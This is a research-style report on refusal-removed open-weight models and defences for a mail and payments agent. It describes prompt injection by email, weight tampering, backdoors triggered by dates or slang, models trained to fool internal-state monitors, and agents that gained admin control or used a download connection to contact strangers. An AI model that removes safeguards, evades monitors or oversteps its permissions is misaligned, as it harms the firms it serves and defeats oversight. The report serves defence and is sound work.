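Access to the mailbox makes the agent's advice much better, because it can find out which suppliers the firm pays, when it pays them and what their invoices look like. If the agent has wider access to the mailbox than the bookkeeper does, it can also do a new kind of harm immediately, by showing him messages he was never meant to see. Outsiders can now influence the agent too, by emailing the firm. If the agent can only read mail and report to the bookkeeper, an instruction hidden in an email might make it mislead him but could not make it send the firm's messages to a stranger.

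When the agent can make payments and delete emails, removing refusal raises the chance of the theft by 56 percentage points. The model is the same in the other two set-ups, but there it cannot pay anybody. The payment may go through within seconds, before any colleague can check it. Deleting the related emails makes the theft harder to discover and the money harder to recover, unless the firm keeps copies that the agent cannot change or delete. A stranger's hidden instruction could now also cost the firm money, and the altered model would be less likely than the original to refuse a plainly fraudulent one.

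The two zeros for the agent that reads mail assume that it stays within its permissions. Mailboxes often contain passwords and login links. If one of these opened the firm's payment system, an agent with a browser could make the payment without permission. The Astra models did something much harder in Zero Energy, where they started without login credentials and gained administrative control.

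## Modified models in circulation and the response to them

After experiments in 2024 showed that directly changing a chat model's weights could stop it from refusing requests, hobbyists began sharing altered models on Hugging Face, the best-known public site for open-weight models. By 2026, free software had automated these changes. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR story published by WXXI News, reports that users need almost no technical knowledge to run one such program, which can finish in a few minutes.

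Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, an AI security company that sells safety testing, told NPR that this once took a senior data scientist but that anybody with a $400 laptop can now do it. A laptop at that price can run only small models. Researchers have suppressed refusals in Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, but altering models of that size is less predictable and can damage them. Kimi K2's successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights and is too big for home computers.

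People who use a modified model through a hosted service don't need the hardware to run it themselves. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that in late August 2026 a start-up launched an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released weeks earlier. According to SC Media, customers can type into a web page or connect their own software to the model, so they can also build agents on it. The start-up offers a moderation layer that lets customers set up their own guardrails, but it had not introduced robust identity checks. Because it controls the machines, it could refuse a customer or block a request, which nobody can do once a person has downloaded a model.

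### How many there are

Published counts of altered models on Hugging Face run from about 600 to over 9,000. They cover different dates and different things.

| Date | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | Models listed as "abliterated" | WXXI News |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models listed as "abliterated" | WXXI News |
| July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models tagged with any of three labels for removed guardrails | Stokel-Walker |
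| November 2026 | Over 9,000 | Models identified by name | A post on the forum LessWrong |

The July figure comes from *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). It is only slightly higher than the May figure, although it covers three labels instead of one and was taken later. This is probably because tags are optional, and a count of tags misses any model that has the word only in its name. The rise from 6,000 to 9,000 between May and November may also be partly growth and partly a different way of searching.

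The first two rows are the best evidence of a trend because they come from the same source and use the same label. They show a tenfold rise in about two years, but they leave out models altered by other methods, such as further training. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that "abliterated" models outnumber models altered by those other methods. If so, the total in May was between 6,000 and 12,000. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a 2025 study of models with their safety training altered, examined 8,608 repositories, which is within that range.

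One altered model may fill several repositories, which are pages of files, because people compress it to different sizes and upload each version separately. One public catalogue that tracks every compressed version lists more than 15,000 altered models by more than 3,600 uploaders, so the number of distinct models must be much smaller. Hugging Face had about 3.27 million public model repositories in late November 2026, so 9,000 altered ones would be roughly 0.3% of the total.

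Download counts might measure use better, but they are also unreliable, because one person may download a model many times and uploaders can inflate the figure. A fake copy of an OpenAI model reached about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours in May 2026, and The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports a suspicion that most of its popularity was artificial. *What does abliteration actually cost* gives about 216,000 downloads for a single altered version of Qwen3.5 27B. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, puts the total for all altered models in the millions. Orr co-founded Alice, the company whose research NPR used, so Orr's account and NPR's are not independent.

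### Evidence of misuse

People run these models on their own computers, offline if they like, so neither the original developer nor Hugging Face sees what they ask. The public evidence of how the models are used therefore comes mostly from people who have described what they did.

WXXI News reports that accounts on X said they had used altered models to make pornography, and that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives for an attack on a named building. It also reports that someone on a cybercrime forum who wanted to make scam calls with AI got a recommendation for a tool for removing guardrails. These claims and this advice do not establish that a model gave useful help or that a crime followed.

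The evidence is firmer for organised cybercrime. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of 212 real cases, which identified eight language models behind commercial services for criminals. The services wrote phishing emails, built phishing websites and produced code to exploit security flaws, and some of them ran on uncensored models. The analysis shows that criminals were selling access to uncensored models, but it does not measure how much extra damage their customers did.

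The most systematic work on terrorist misuse measures how models respond to prompts. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of technology, published a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Each test used one text prompt and one response, with no jailbreak or second attempt. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed. Each prompt came in three versions, one with an openly harmful purpose, one with no particular purpose, and one with a claim to be doing research.

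The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous and then supplied the content. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, although the technical content stayed the same. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two thirds of those about operational security, planning by agents and autonomous operations.

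Two of the 27 models were altered copies, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model gave the same number of responses, the other 25 must have fully refused about 61%. Removing refusals therefore made a large difference, but even the unaltered models did not fully refuse more than a third of requests.

The pilot also tried to address the objection that anybody could find the same information with a search engine. The testers had an agent run equivalent web searches and compared the results with the models' answers. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what the searches had found. A single answer is a lenient threshold, and the results for any one model are rough because each gave only about 90 responses. Even if an answer looks accurate, the person who reads it may not be able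 to act on it.

Sceptics of this threat argue that terrorists favour technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get, and that AI will make them somewhat more efficient without transforming what they do. Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this argument but concludes that these preferences make altered models a threat, because a model on a private computer is cheap and simple, and no company can log the conversation or close the account. The organisation worries most about individuals who radicalise themselves, for whom a long series of small encouragements may matter more than one set of instructions. This is plausible, but the pilot did not test it, because no conversation went beyond one reply.

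The argument lacks evidence from real attacks. The organisation's tracker lists more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases involve at least 11 tools of all kinds, and the published total does not show whether any of them was an altered model. The organisation points out that arrests and prosecutions lag behind events by months or years. That delay could explain why no clear case has come to light, but the absence is equally consistent with there being few such cases.

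### The case for altered models and the case against

Security testers want models that will imitate an attacker. A company testing whether its staff would fall for a phishing email, or whether its agent would resist a hostile one, needs someone to write the text, and ordinary models often refuse. According to SC Media's summary of a TechCrunch interview, the start-up's co-founder said the goal is to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by modelling bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said police could use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

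The developer of the removal program that NPR describes compares a language model to a search engine and objects to a very small number of companies deciding what everyone else may ask. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He is working to keep his program available in case platforms take altered models down.

Critics respond that criminals can download the same models that testers use. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared altered models to sociopaths and predicted that people would use them for harm. Hunter sees legitimate uses for the models, but their manner disturbed him. Some of them cheerfully praised the idea of building a bomb, and he fears how that could affect a lonely person with nobody else to talk to.

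Security testing is the strongest argument for allowing access to altered models, but it supports more limited access than a public download. A testing firm could use an altered model under contract, with its identity checked and its requests logged. Some firms find the altered models valuable, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. The political argument requires open access because the developer objects to someone else deciding who qualifies, and the number of testers using these models won't settle that disagreement.

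### What else an altered copy may contain

Somebody who downloads an altered model trusts a stranger to have removed the refusals and changed nothing else. The stranger could also have added a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger occurs in the text. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that they could add one to an agent by changing fewer than ten neurons that the model seldom used. The agent carried out an attacker's command when the trigger appeared, but behaved normally in standard safety tests. In one example, described in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the trigger was a change of date, after which the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's code with whatever permissions it already had. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

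Ordinary testing is a poor way to find such a trigger. If one prompt in 100,000 contains it, a test with 1,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing the model's weights with the original developer's weights. Implanting a backdoor tends to change the weights a lot in a few places, while ordinary further training changes them broadly.

This comparison is harder to interpret for an altered model, because its file is expected to differ from the original. An inspector would have to decide which differences removed the refusals and which did something else. Microsoft drew its distinction between broad and concentrated changes for ordinary training. It may help here, but it would need testing on models with their refusals removed.

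Detection methods that work without the original model are less dependable. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoors in open-weight models (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, 2026). Backdoored models tend to leak the examples used to train the backdoor, so the scanner extracts text that the model has memorised. It then ranks suspicious phrases by how strongly they disturb the model's attention and narrow its range of outputs. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor made by editing neurons directly might leave no training examples for the scanner to extract.

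*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of detection methods on the same set of models. Some could detect tampering, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes triggers that are writing styles, such as heavy youth slang, so there is no fixed phrase to search for. One kind of backdoor in these experiments switches off refusals when the trigger appears. The researchers also trained some models to match the internal states of clean ones on the backdoor examples, which would defeat a monitor that compares those states.

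Steering has not solved the problem either. In a November 2026 experiment on 16 backdoored models, steering along a direction from a probe did no better than steering along random directions. Steering can switch off refusal, but it may be of little use for finding other changes someone has made to a model.

The attacks that users have actually met are cruder. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a researcher's scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site in November 2026. The scan found five malicious ones, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. Five is a very small share of the total, though a scan for known kinds of malware cannot find a backdoor in the weights. Two of them were advertised as "uncensored", and in each of those the attacker had attached a Windows remote-control program to the end of the model file. In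 the May campaign with the fake OpenAI model, one of six related repositories also had "uncensored" in its name, so the label evidently attracts people whom attackers want to reach.

### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face announced its current approach to moderation in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023). According to ConductAtlas' third-party summary, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must take steps in advance to reduce the risk that others will use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face may remove content and suspend accounts, and users can complain about its decisions. ConductAtlas reads another clause as letting the company act case by case on new machine learning risks, even when an upload does not clearly break a listed rule.

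Removing a general-purpose model's refusals makes it more likely to produce both kinds of material, so a strict reading of the duty could cover most altered models. Hugging Face evidently reads the duty more loosely. Stokel-Walker found that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many other altered models stayed up. It seems to respond more to how an uploader advertises a model than to what the model will do. That rule is easy to apply, but uploaders can easily avoid it by writing a blander description.

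Enforcement is easier to assess for image tools, where Hugging Face's policy is clearer because it forbids sexual content made without consent. The European non-profit AI Forensics gave nine of the most popular image-editing tools on the site a picture of a woman and asked for a topless version, and seven produced one. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* adds that only 3% of the hosted applications the group audited checked their output. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that the company had removed some tools after earlier reports by journalists, but that many similar ones were still available. Even with a clear rule, the company has depended heavily on outsiders to find violations. Altered language models are harder to police, because they have legitimate uses and a reviewer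 can't tell from a model file what users will ask it to do.

### Lawmakers and the law

In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched NCITE demonstrate altered models. Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available this software was on "kind of the black market", though anyone can find these models by searching a public website. WXXI News reports the lawmakers' concern but mentions no resulting bill.

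The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that release open-weight models. Article 53 requires the provider of any general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It exempts providers of free and open-source models from some further paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 51 presumes such risk when training has used more than $10^{25}$ operations. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence these risks. A company that releases a very large open-weight model should therefore consider refusal removal, but the Act sets no standard for how well the model must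 resist it.

The person who removes the refusals is nearly always outside these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations, the threshold is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 10^{25} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

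The guidelines use computing as a sign of how much a modification changes a model. A computer that performs $10^{13}$ operations a second would take more than 10,000 years to reach their threshold, while refusal removal can take minutes. The sign fails for refusal removal, which takes very little computing but greatly changes what the model will do.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a similar gap. It covers developers who have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, so it does not cover someone who only alters another developer's model. Covered developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify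 or copy, so it covers the release of weights, but its provision on protecting weights from tampering applies to unreleased ones. New York has also passed a law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, that is aimed at large developers.

| Who | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Company that releases the weights | Copyright policy and training summary; testing and risk reduction for the largest models | Public report and incident reports for the largest models; a safety framework if revenue is high enough |
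| Person who removes the refusals | Normally no duties as a model provider | No duties unless they did frontier-scale training themselves |
| Site that hosts the altered copy | No specific duty to check for removed refusals | No specific duty |

In Europe, the Digital Services Act also requires a hosting site to give people a way to report illegal content, but an altered language model is not illegal merely because it answers every request. If the start-up's hosted service has customers in Europe, Article 50 of the AI Act may require it to make clear that they are dealing with an AI system, but no article of that Act requires a general-purpose chatbot to refuse anything in particular.

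Ordinary criminal law applies to people who use an altered model for fraud or violence. The legal gap concerns making and distributing the model, and it also exists for other tools. Transformer notes that sharing sexual images of people without their consent is illegal in both the United States and Britain, but that neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing the tools that make them, although Britain had passed one.

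For now, much of the responsibility falls on whoever runs the model. The law firm Akerman advises organisations to treat safety training in open-weight models as a removable feature, and to check whether anyone could alter the weights they run or whether a supplier already has.

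## Defences inside the model and controls outside it

Whether a defence works depends on who runs the agent, because that person can usually switch it off. An honest operator may accidentally weaken a model's refusals while steering it for a harmless purpose, or may download a model without knowing that a stranger has tampered with it. In both cases the operator wants the remaining defences and will leave them on. An operator who removed the refusals on purpose will disable any other defence that gets in the way. The only defences left against that operator are those that are hard to remove from the weights and those that other people control, such as a bank's checks on payments.

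### An honest operator whose steering has side effects

Steering may weaken trained refusal, so the operator needs a backup that does not depend on refusal. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early one. Refusal training teaches a model to decline, but the internal states that produce harmful text remain, and an attack that gets past the refusal can still reach them. Circuit breakers disrupt those states, so a model that has started a harmful answer cannot continue it sensibly.

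The researchers trained each model further on two sets of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations. Writing $h$ for the original model's state and $h'$ for the new model's state on the same text, the training minimises

$$L = a\,\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{harmful}},\, h'_{\text{harmful}})\bigr) + b\,\lVert h_{\text{ordinary}} - h'_{\text{ordinary}}\rVert$$

The cosine starts at 1, because the two models are initially identical, and falls to 0 when the new state on harmful text is perpendicular to the old one. The second term keeps the states on ordinary text where they were. During training $a$ falls and $b$ rises, so the model first learns to disrupt its states on harmful text and then increasingly to preserve those on ordinary text.

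Circuit breakers cut average compliance with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral 7B, across plain requests and nine kinds of attack. One attack, which steered the model away from refusal, succeeded on 91.2% of requests with the original Llama but on only 8.7% with circuit breakers. This result is the most relevant to an operator who steers a model, because circuit breakers still prevented most harmful compliance when trained refusal had failed.

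Zou and colleagues also gave Llama 100 requests for harmful actions through tools. When they forced the answer to begin with a tool's name, circuit breakers still reduced compliance by more than 80%. Steering a model towards JSON also influences how its answer begins, though less strongly, so the result is encouraging for developers who need structured output.

The protection is narrower than these averages suggest. When the researchers trained circuit breakers only on cybercrime, attacks succeeded on 4.4% of cybercrime requests but on 80.1% of requests for misinformation. Harmless further training can also undo circuit breakers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used them to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, but the suppression rapidly failed after training on encyclopedia text. Steering a model that has circuit breakers may leave most of their protection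 in place, but fine-tuning it may remove that protection without the operator noticing.

Steering can also restore refusals. The simplest way is to add the refusal direction on every request, but this makes a model refuse harmless requests too. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B in *AlphaSteer*. Adding the direction blocked every jailbreak in their tests, but reduced the share of harmless, dangerous-sounding questions that the model answered from 92.4% to 4.0%.

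AlphaSteer therefore computes a different push for each request from the request's own internal state:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the steering and $\Delta$ is a matrix that should turn harmless states into zero and harmful states into the refusal direction $r$. To find $\Delta$, the researchers collect states from many harmless requests and find the directions along which those states have almost no component. They keep only the part of each state along those directions, then fit $\Delta$ to map the remaining part of harmful states to $r$.

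Suppose all harmless states have the form $(x, 0)$, a harmful request has the state (3, 2), and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). The method ignores the first number and multiplies the second by (0.3, 0.4), so the harmful request gets the full push toward refusal, (0.6, 0.8). A harmless state of (5, 0) gets no push. A disguised harmful request at (4, 1) gets (0.3, 0.4), which is half the full push and may be too little. In a real model, harmless states have at least a small component in most directions. The method treats the smallest components as zero, so it leaves ordinary requests nearly, but not exactly, unchanged.

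They tested three models on seven kinds of jailbreak and on four sets of ordinary tasks, which included mathematics and following instructions.

| Model | Jailbreaks blocked, original → AlphaSteer | Blocked with circuit breakers | Ordinary tasks, original → AlphaSteer | Ordinary tasks with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 92% | 84% | 67.1 → 67.3 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% → 97% | 87% | 77.6 → 75.9 | 33.9 |
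| Gemma 2 9B | 25% → 98% | 70% | 63.8 → 62.4 | 58.4 |

The large losses with circuit breakers conflict with the 2024 study, which found a drop of less than 1% on its own ability tests. The two teams used mostly different models and tests, and Sheng and colleagues tested circuit breakers as a rival to their own method, AlphaSteer, so the table may overstate AlphaSteer's advantage. AlphaSteer's near-perfect record on ordinary tasks does not depend on that comparison. Sheng and colleagues say they do not know how well it works on larger models or on models that reason before answering.

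They also did not combine AlphaSteer with steering for another purpose. A developer who steers a model towards Portuguese changes the states that AlphaSteer reads, so its push on harmless requests may no longer be near zero. The developer would probably have to recompute the matrix from the steered model. The same mathematics could also restrict the Portuguese steering so that it leaves harmful requests alone. Li and Kasneci's correction undid most of the damage in Llama, which suggests that this kind of repair is possible.

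### Monitors that read internal states

An operator can also monitor a model's internal states for signs of misuse without changing the model. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, built a monitor that applies readable rules. They defined 23 "cognitive elements", small pieces of behaviour or subject matter such as making a threat, discussing tax, or telling someone to send something. For each element, they collected a few hundred example sentences and had the model revise them while thinking about the element. They then trained a small classifier to recognise the elements from the resulting internal states.

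The rules combine elements with "and", "or" and "not". The rule for online shopping scams fires when a conversation has involved personal information, payment tools and at least one of seven instructions, such as to buy, click or send something. An operator can see which words set off a rule, and can rewrite the rule without retraining the classifier if the classifier already covers the elements in the new version.

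Across nine kinds of misuse in Mistral 7B, the GAVEL monitor averaged 0.96 in balanced accuracy (guessing would give 0.5) and raised almost no false alarms on related harmless conversations. Circuit breakers averaged 0.69 in the same comparison and did no better than guessing on romance and shopping scams. These scams develop over many messages that may each look innocent, whereas the 2024 study of circuit breakers concentrated on single exchanges. GAVEL slowed the model by less than 1%, adding 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 it needed for each token.

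A language model wrote both the example sentences and the test conversations, which probably made the test easier. In two outside collections, GAVEL raised false alarms on 8.8% and 0.8% of conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is misuse and the monitor catches 95% of those, then in 100,000 conversations it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 800 to 8,800 false alarms. Only 1% to 11% of its alarms would be real. At those rates, an operator could use an alarm to pause a payment for a second look, but not to shut down the agent every time.

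The operator would need to rewrite the shopping rule for an agent that handles a firm's bills. Ordinary bookkeeping also involves personal information, payments and requests to send things, so the rule could constantly flag legitimate work. The operator might require another element, such as the agent posing as a human, but the rule would then miss scams that lack it.

Reading internal states can catch harmful conversations that reading text misses. Rozenfeld and colleagues diluted harmful conversations with harmless chatter. GPT-4, which had matched GAVEL on the undiluted versions, then caught as few as 12% in one category, while GAVEL still caught more than 85% in every category. They left for future work whether an attacker could make a model misbehave without activating the elements GAVEL looks for. They tested only models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights. SC Media's *New AI security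 approach analyzes model internals* (2026) still described GAVEL as a research project in July 2026.

The model's owner has to install the monitor and keep it running. An honest operator who steers a model has good reason to do this, but should retrain the monitor's classifier on the steered model, because steering may have changed the internal states the classifier uses as input. Retraining is fairly easy because the example sentences are plain text and work with any model.

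### An honest operator running a tampered model

If a stranger has altered the model, they may have removed any circuit breakers along with the refusals. AlphaSteer and GAVEL are more promising in this case because the operator can compute both from the downloaded model. Models that have lost their refusals often still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so either method may have a usable signal.

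However, neither method has a published result on a maliciously tampered model. A careful attacker could also train the model to fool the monitor, as researchers did in the backdoor experiments. The safest course is to get the weights from the original developer. An operator who cannot be sure the weights are untampered needs controls that work whatever the weights contain.

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice on agents in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). It warns that language models have no dependable internal boundary between instructions and data, and advises developers to use ordinary software, rather than the model's judgement, to limit what the whole system can do. The warning is about hidden instructions in outside content, but the same precaution is needed for a model with a hidden backdoor.

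**Least privilege** means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it in its general catalogue of security controls and applies it to both users and programs that act for them. A firm could let its agent read the folder where invoices arrive but not the rest of the mailbox. It could also let the agent prepare payments to suppliers on an approved list but not add suppliers to that list. If a stranger's email or a hidden trigger took control of the agent, the agent could misuse only the access it had been given.

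Splitting the work between two agents reduces the danger further. One agent could read incoming mail and fill in a form with the supplier, amount and invoice number, and ordinary software could check the form against the firm's orders before a second agent prepares the payment. An instruction hidden in an email could reach the second agent only through those three fields. This makes the system less flexible, since the agents cannot deal with an unusual invoice by themselves.

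**Isolated execution** means running the agent in a sandbox. If the agent can connect only to the firm's mail server and bank, a backdoor like the one Microsoft's researchers demonstrated cannot fetch a program from the attacker's site. The restriction must be tight, because AISI's agents used a connection meant for downloading tools to open accounts and write to strangers. An operator can avoid that risk by installing the tools beforehand, so the agent doesn't need the connection.

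Isolation cannot block a channel that the agent needs for its job. If an agent can email anyone, a tampered model can send the firm's accounts to a stranger, even from inside a perfect sandbox. Restricting the agent to approved addresses would prevent this, but would also stop it from answering new customers.

**Approval** suits actions that are hard to undo. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) recommends limiting an agent's tools and data in advance and requiring human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible step. Asking for approval of every action would make the approver careless, so a mail and payments agent would draft replies and sort messages freely but need approval for payments, permanent deletions and messages to new contacts.

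The approver also needs information that the agent cannot alter. A tampered model might describe a payment as "the usual rent" while entering a different account number. The approval screen should therefore show the payee and amount as the bank received them, not the agent's summary.

**Checks enforced by the service** go on working even if the operator's own machines are compromised. A bank can refuse a payment above a daily limit, delay the first payment to a new payee or require a second person to confirm. These checks make it possible to put a ceiling on the damage without knowing anything about the model. If the bank caps the agent's payments at $D$ a day and the firm examines its account every $T$ days, then

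$$\text{loss before anyone looks} \le D \times T$$

With a daily cap of \$2,000 and an examination every five days, the agent can steal at most \$10,000 between examinations, however willing and skilled it is. This limit holds only if the agent cannot raise the cap itself, which is another reason to keep its access narrow.

### An operator who removed the refusals on purpose

Someone who runs the model on their own machine to misuse it can delete the monitor, leave out AlphaSteer and connect any tool they like. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also fit AlphaSteer's matrix to the reversed refusal direction to make jailbreaks easier. The model's developer can influence such use only through safeguards it builds into the weights before release, and it needs to know whether they will last.

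Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested safeguards by altering the models as well as their inputs. They tested 65 models in the part of the study on suppressing knowledge of dangerous biology. Of these, 64 came from applying eight suppression methods and saving a model at eight stages of training for each, and the other was a publicly released model. They also tested nine existing models trained for different levels of refusal, including one built to comply with everything. They used five attacks that changed only the input and six that changed the model's weights or internal states.

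Testing inputs alone understates the risk for two separate reasons. Let $H(m, x)$ be the harmfulness of model $m$'s answer to input $x$. Write $m_0$ for the released model, $T$ for the inputs that testers tried, $X$ for all possible inputs and $M$ for all the versions that somebody could make, including $m_0$ itself. Then

$$\max_{x \in T} H(m_0, x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} H(m_0, x) \;\le\; \max_{m \in M,\; x \in X} H(m, x)$$

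The first gap exists because testers cannot try every input. There are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, and an attacker may find one that the testers missed. The second gap exists because the owner of the weights can change the model, and tests of the original cannot show how the changed model will behave.

Circuit breakers lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice biology exam from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best attack through inputs raised the score only to 28%. A tester who tried only input attacks would have judged the knowledge safely suppressed, but the best attack on the model itself raised the score to 66%.

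All the suppression methods that left the models useful failed within 16 steps of further training. One method, TAR, resisted better, with a score of 36% after the strongest attack, but its model could barely hold a conversation. The attacks on weights used at most 128 examples. Some were biology papers, so the models could have learned a little from them, but so few examples are unlikely to have taught them most of what they recovered.

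Tests that altered the model also helped to predict its vulnerability to input attacks. In 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two kinds of further training did at least as well as the best input attack. It did so in 60 models when compared with private attacks from AISI. A company that never releases its weights could therefore use such tests as a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve. However, Che and colleagues derived all their models from Llama 3 8B, so the pattern may differ in models with another base.

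*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of the models had added defences, including circuit breakers. The study applied nine kinds of tampering to every model, with 40 variations of each. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge. Without that condition, the strongest attack on Qwen3 8B cut its knowledge score from 59% to 18%, leaving a model that agreed to every request but was much less useful to a criminal.

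At least one attack worked well on each of the 21 models, scoring above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 (a refusal) to 1. In a smaller set of tests, two larger models with 32 and 70 billion weights were no harder to alter.

The defences worked better against accidental damage than against deliberate tampering. CRL, a successor to circuit breakers, lowered Llama's average harmfulness after harmless further training from 0.35 to 0.26, but after malicious tampering the average was 0.85 with or without it. Hossain and colleagues also tested a weak attack in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. After they tuned another defence, Booster, for that attack, it reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but it failed against the full-strength version. A developer can reasonably add such defences to help honest customers who fine-tune the model, as long as nobody relies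 on them to stop someone determined to misuse it.

### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

All the defences in that test are meant to make a model refuse requests it could carry out. *Deep Ignorance* instead examined what happens if the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues flagged training documents that contained at least two terms connected with biological threats, and used a classifier to separate dangerous material from ordinary biology. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data.

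The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated ones. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the dangerous topics, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had. Harmless further training did not restore this knowledge either. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

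The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since someone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get. Their biology material came from a larger collection of datasets and tests that reportedly cost more than \$200,000 to make. From this they infer that good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, and that genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But an attacker can also download an unfiltered model, so filtering protects the public only to the extent that filtered models contain knowledge that no unfiltered model does.

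An agent with a search tool can get round the defence more easily. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but combining further training with the supplied text defeated every defence the researchers had. They point out that a person who can find the information with a search tool may not need the model. That is true of a single fact, but an agent could still save its user a lot of work by collecting and applying many facts.

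Filtering training data also seems better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at changing its behaviour. Earlier attempts to remove toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to attack. The researchers suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small set of documents, but can develop a tendency such as rudeness or compliance without seeing any particular document. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of fairly weak models that had not been trained as chatbots. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering their own data, but as of August 2025 none had published enough detail for outsiders to judge the results.

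Filtering does little to prevent fraud. Writing a false invoice takes the same knowledge as writing a real one, so a developer could not remove that knowledge without making the model useless for office work.

### A mail and payments agent under each adversary

The table applies these defences to an agent that reads a firm's mail and pays its bills. The entries for the tampered model are partly inference, because the published tests did not cover this exact case.

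| Defence | Honest operator, steering with side effects | Honest operator, tampered model | Operator who removed refusals on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Useful backup, poor on slow scams | May already be gone | Further training undoes them |
| AlphaSteer | May restore refusals if recomputed after steering | Might help, untested | He leaves it out |
| Filtered training data | Hardly affects fraud | Hardly affects fraud | Hardly affects fraud |
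| Monitor of internal states | Useful for pausing suspicious payments | May catch crude changes, could miss careful ones | He switches it off |
| Least privilege | Limits mistakes to known suppliers and one mail folder | Also limits what a backdoor can reach | Works only if someone else sets the permissions |
| Isolated execution | Keeps errors away from other systems | Blocks contact with the attacker's site | Works only if someone else runs the machine |
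| Approval | Catches wrong payments if requests are few | Works if the screen shows the bank's data | Works only if someone else approves |
| Checks by the bank or mail provider | Work | Work | Work, within limits |

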